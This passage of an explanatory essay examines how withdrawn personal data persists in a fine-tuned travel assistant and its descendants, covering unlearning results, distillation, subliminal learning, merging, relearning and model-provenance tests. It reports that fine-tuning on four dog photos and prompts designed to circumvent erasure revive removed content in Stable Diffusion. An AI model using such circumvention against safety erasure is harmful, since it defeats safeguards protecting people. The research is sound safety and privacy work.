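MUTE did much better than retraining, but a lower rate isn't always more accurate. The reference model, trained without the withdrawn runs, still performed the behaviour 62% as often as the original model, presumably because it had learned something similar from other recordings. MUTE pushed the rate well below that level, so it suppressed more than the withdrawn runs had contributed.

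Some evidence of the withdrawn runs also remained. A membership test on them gave 0.659, compared with an ideal of 0.5. The same test gave 0.322 for the reference, so 0.5 may be the wrong target.

MUTE came closer to the reference when the request covered a whole client. Its regeneration rate was 0.118, compared with 0.160 for the reference and 0.802 for retraining. But its success rate on the remaining tasks was only 40.5%, while retraining's was 56.2%. When the request covered a whole task, the regeneration rate was zero for both MUTE and the reference, and 1 for retraining.

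Setting runs aside was essential, because without that step the regeneration rate for a set of runs rose from 0.317 to 0.78. In another test, the behaviour returned within four rounds after the data owner gave consent again.

A's developer could keep a similar ledger with little effort, since it only has to record which version of the adapter produced each transcript. The developer would need to start the ledger before anyone withdraws permission.

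### Models trained on A's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that when a teacher recites its training data, it exposes its students to that data.

Student models seem to inherit little of the text their teacher memorised word for word. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, gave models the first 50 tokens of a million training passages and checked whether they could reproduce the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary model of the student's size had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. A student trained on the teacher's written answers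 reproduced 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorised passages as one trained on the teacher's output probabilities.

These figures don't settle Dana's case, because the student had read the same passages as the teacher, whereas another company's student would know about her only through A. The test also wouldn't count a paraphrase of her medical details. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students could learn facts their teachers had memorised even when the researchers left those facts out of the students' training examples, because the teacher's probabilities carried the information. Most of its experiments used small models and artificial data.

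A student can also pick up a habit from data that doesn't mention it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teachers to prefer a particular animal and had them write sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers often came to prefer the same animal. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the architectures differed, the effect appeared in only 14% of students and was typically 2.5 points. Searching a student's training data for the word "aisle" could therefore miss a preference for aisle seats.

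Distillation can also filter out material if the developer first suppresses it in the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then used three unlearning methods to suppress its Korean. The model quickly relearned Korean when trained further. A new model, trained from random starting weights to imitate the suppressed one, learned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language.

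A student that began with the old weights instead of random ones quickly relearned Korean, even after training to imitate a teacher never trained on Korean. Training from random weights takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the old weights before distillation. At the strongest setting, this worked as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computing power. The experiments removed whole skills, and removing one person's details may work differently.

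*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes how a teacher model instructed to treat a fact as unknown can still teach that fact to the student. If the student's reply already contains half of the forgotten answer, the teacher tends to complete it, and the student learns the answer again. The remedy is to block the forgotten words in the teacher's predictions.

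The order of events therefore matters most for Dana. A student model trained after A's company has cleaned the adapter may learn little or nothing about her. The cleaning does not change a student trained last month, so its owner would have to deal with it separately.

### Merging and further training

Merging combines models by adding the changes that training made to their weights. Suppose another company adds half of the change from A's adapter and half of the change from a hotel adapter to a base model. If it kept both adapters and a record of how much of each it added, it could repeat the merge without A's adapter.

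That would remove what A's adapter learned from every customer. Separating Dana's share is harder. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, treat a jointly trained model as if it were a merged one, estimate the part that came from a chosen category of data, and subtract it. This works for categories that the model represents distinctly, such as one kind of picture, but they found that it can't separate an arbitrary set of individual records. Dana's transcripts may be closer to such a set than to a distinct category.

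Merging may weaken Dana's influence anyway. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found that averaging two models preserves what both have learned but quickly degrades what only one has. However, according to *Model Merging* (2026), developers commonly merge a fine-tuned model with its base model to recover skills that fine-tuning damaged. Merging a cleaned adapter with an old copy might recover her details in the same way.

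Ordinary fine-tuning can also restore what approximate unlearning removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model was made to forget questions about business, and training it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry undid the forgetting. The paper's own tests suggest that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. Later training on other customers' travel transcripts could therefore restore what A's company had removed, because one customer's transcripts are likely to look much like another's. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that with one common unlearning method, the forgetting rapidly weakened as later training continued. It proposes a method that holds up better.

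Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found the same weakness in image models. They removed guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and then trained the model on four photographs of a dog. The table shows how often prompts for the erased content still produced it, before and after this training.

| Erased content | ESD | Co-Erasing | SHACE |
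|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 2% → 24% | 0% → 14% | 0% → 6% |
| Nudity | 44% → 50% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 6% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% → 8% | 2% → 8% | 0% → 4% |

ESD and Co-Erasing are existing methods, and Li and colleagues developed SHACE. They noticed that some parts of the network tend to return to their original behaviour during later training, so SHACE changes other parts. The problem was larger with prompts designed to get around the erasure. For nudity, these prompts succeeded against Co-Erasing 12% of the time before training on the dog photographs and 77% afterwards.

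Recovery was partial and varied by method. One older method kept Van Gogh's style at 2% throughout. But none of the methods, including SHACE, can guarantee that the content won't return if somebody deliberately retrains the model on it.

Nothing from Dana's data can be recovered from a model that was retrained from the start without it. If A's company plans to release the adapter or keep training it, this is a strong reason to retrain instead of adjusting the weights.

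### Recognising a descendant

A's company has to find a descendant of the adapter before it can ask anyone to remove Dana's data from it. Comparing hashes can identify an exact copy but not an altered one. Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that written records of a model's origins depend on honest distributors.

One method for detecting whether a language model descends from another compares their weights. It multiplies certain weight matrices within each block of the network, removes a pattern that all trained networks of this type share, and measures how similar the remainders are. In tests on small language models, every fine-tuned, merged or compressed descendant scored at least 0.855, and every unrelated model scored 0.004 or less. Rearranging the weights to disguise a copy didn't change the score.

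Distilled student models scored near zero on the test because they inherit the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. The test also requires access to both models' weights, and it can't show which model came first.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model is related to an original model, with no access to the suspect beyond asking it questions. It finds 40 multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. Scholars similarly trace copies of old manuscripts by looking for inherited variations in the text. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. The best of four earlier methods found 19.4% of related pairs.

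Even a 1% error rate produces many false matches in a large search. If 10 of 10,000 public models were descended from A's, Stemma would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. Stemma also assumes that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to evade it. Its designers warn against using it as the only basis for enforcement.

Some models are derived from several earlier models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that looks for all of them at once and limits the chance of missing one. The method was tested on lineages up to three generations deep.

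All these methods could mislead in A's case, because A's developer trained the adapter on a base model that many other companies may also use. Those companies' models would look related to A's whether or not they contain anything from the adapter. Random codes planted in A's training data would be more specific evidence, if they survived whatever the other company did to the weights.

### What a developer can do about copies

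| Measure | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Give every user the corrected version at once | Answers that users have already saved or trained on |
| Licence terms | Create a duty to update or delete | Unknown holders, and licences that nobody can revoke |
| Recall notice | Tell known holders which version to stop using | Holders who don't receive it or ignore it |
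| Version registry | Let software refuse a withdrawn version | Software that doesn't check, and altered copies |

A company has the most control over a model it hosts. If customers can reach A only through its company's servers, the company can replace the adapter overnight, and every later request will use the new one. The company can also stop an old version from running.

A downloaded adapter runs on somebody else's computer without contacting the company, so the company has no token to cancel and no later request to refuse. The company could add a program that checks for a valid licence before loading the weights, but anyone who has the weights can load them with different software. The company can only make a legal claim or ask the holder to delete the file, and even if the holder agrees, the company can't verify that no other copy exists.

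Much of that claim depends on the terms of the original release. Meta's licences for its Llama models let it end the agreement if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for downloadable models, grants copyright permission irrevocably, so a company that released an adapter under it couldn't withdraw that permission just because a customer had withdrawn consent. Data protection law might still require the holder to act. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but a user who is no longer in contact with the developer may never learn of a newer one.

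In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. Other users made it available again by uploading their own copies. In 2026, Li and colleagues used that version for most of their experiments.

Recall notices work best when the company knows who has the adapter. A company that requires an account before each download can contact every account holder. The notice can also help the company meet its duty to inform recipients of an erasure. It should identify the withdrawn version by its hash, offer a replacement, and ask recipients to forward the notice to anyone they gave a copy. A registry could publish the same information in a form that software can check automatically, but it would need to list known descendants separately because their hashes differ.

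### Where tracing should stop

Each descendant can have descendants of its own, so deletions can spread from one to the next. This can happen between shards in the design by Deeraj S K and colleagues, and their proof does not limit how far the deletions spread. It could also happen between companies if A's answers trained a student model whose answers trained another.

A cut-off would end the search once the measured influence fell below some level. The main argument for it is that influence often fades. Borkar and colleagues' student model kept fewer than 1% of the passages that only its teacher had memorised. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that a student can learn from one teacher about a subject it never saw directly, then partly forget it when trained by a different teacher. Following every trace would also harm people who haven't withdrawn anything.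 Omar's transcripts could be set aside just because A worked on his trip after learning from Dana.

*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) offers a different rule for where deletion stops in an agent's stored memories. Its method counts the sources behind each item and separates items that came only from deleted data from those that also have other sources. It avoids deleting the shared items outright. This protects Omar, but a shared summary can still contain Dana's medical details.

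The case against a cut-off is that measured influence may be low only because the measurement is poor. Ding and colleagues found, for example, that MUTE's own score ranked affected runs above unaffected ones 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. MUTE still worked because its threshold was low enough to set aside nearly every run made after the withdrawn data entered training. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.45 increased the regeneration rate for a set of runs from 0.317 to 0.84. A likelihood ratio calculated separately for each run ranked them correctly 80% of the time, which suggests that better measurements are possible.

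Influence can also take a form that the measurement isn't designed to detect. The number sequences in Tang and colleagues' experiments, for example, didn't mention animals. *Position* (2026) describes a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no permission to use. The model may keep the ability it gained even if it can't reproduce any of the solutions. Later training can also revive suppressed material, so a model that passes a test may later fail it.

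As with stored memories, a looser rule such as a cut-off may be enough for a seat preference but not for Dana's medical details. The company should test each descendant it can reach directly for those details, however low its inherited ledger score. An exact copy of the adapter should never fall below a cut-off, because it contains everything the original did. The company should also keep the ledger after it stops tracing, so that it can resume if somebody later extracts Dana's details from a model it had decided to leave alone.
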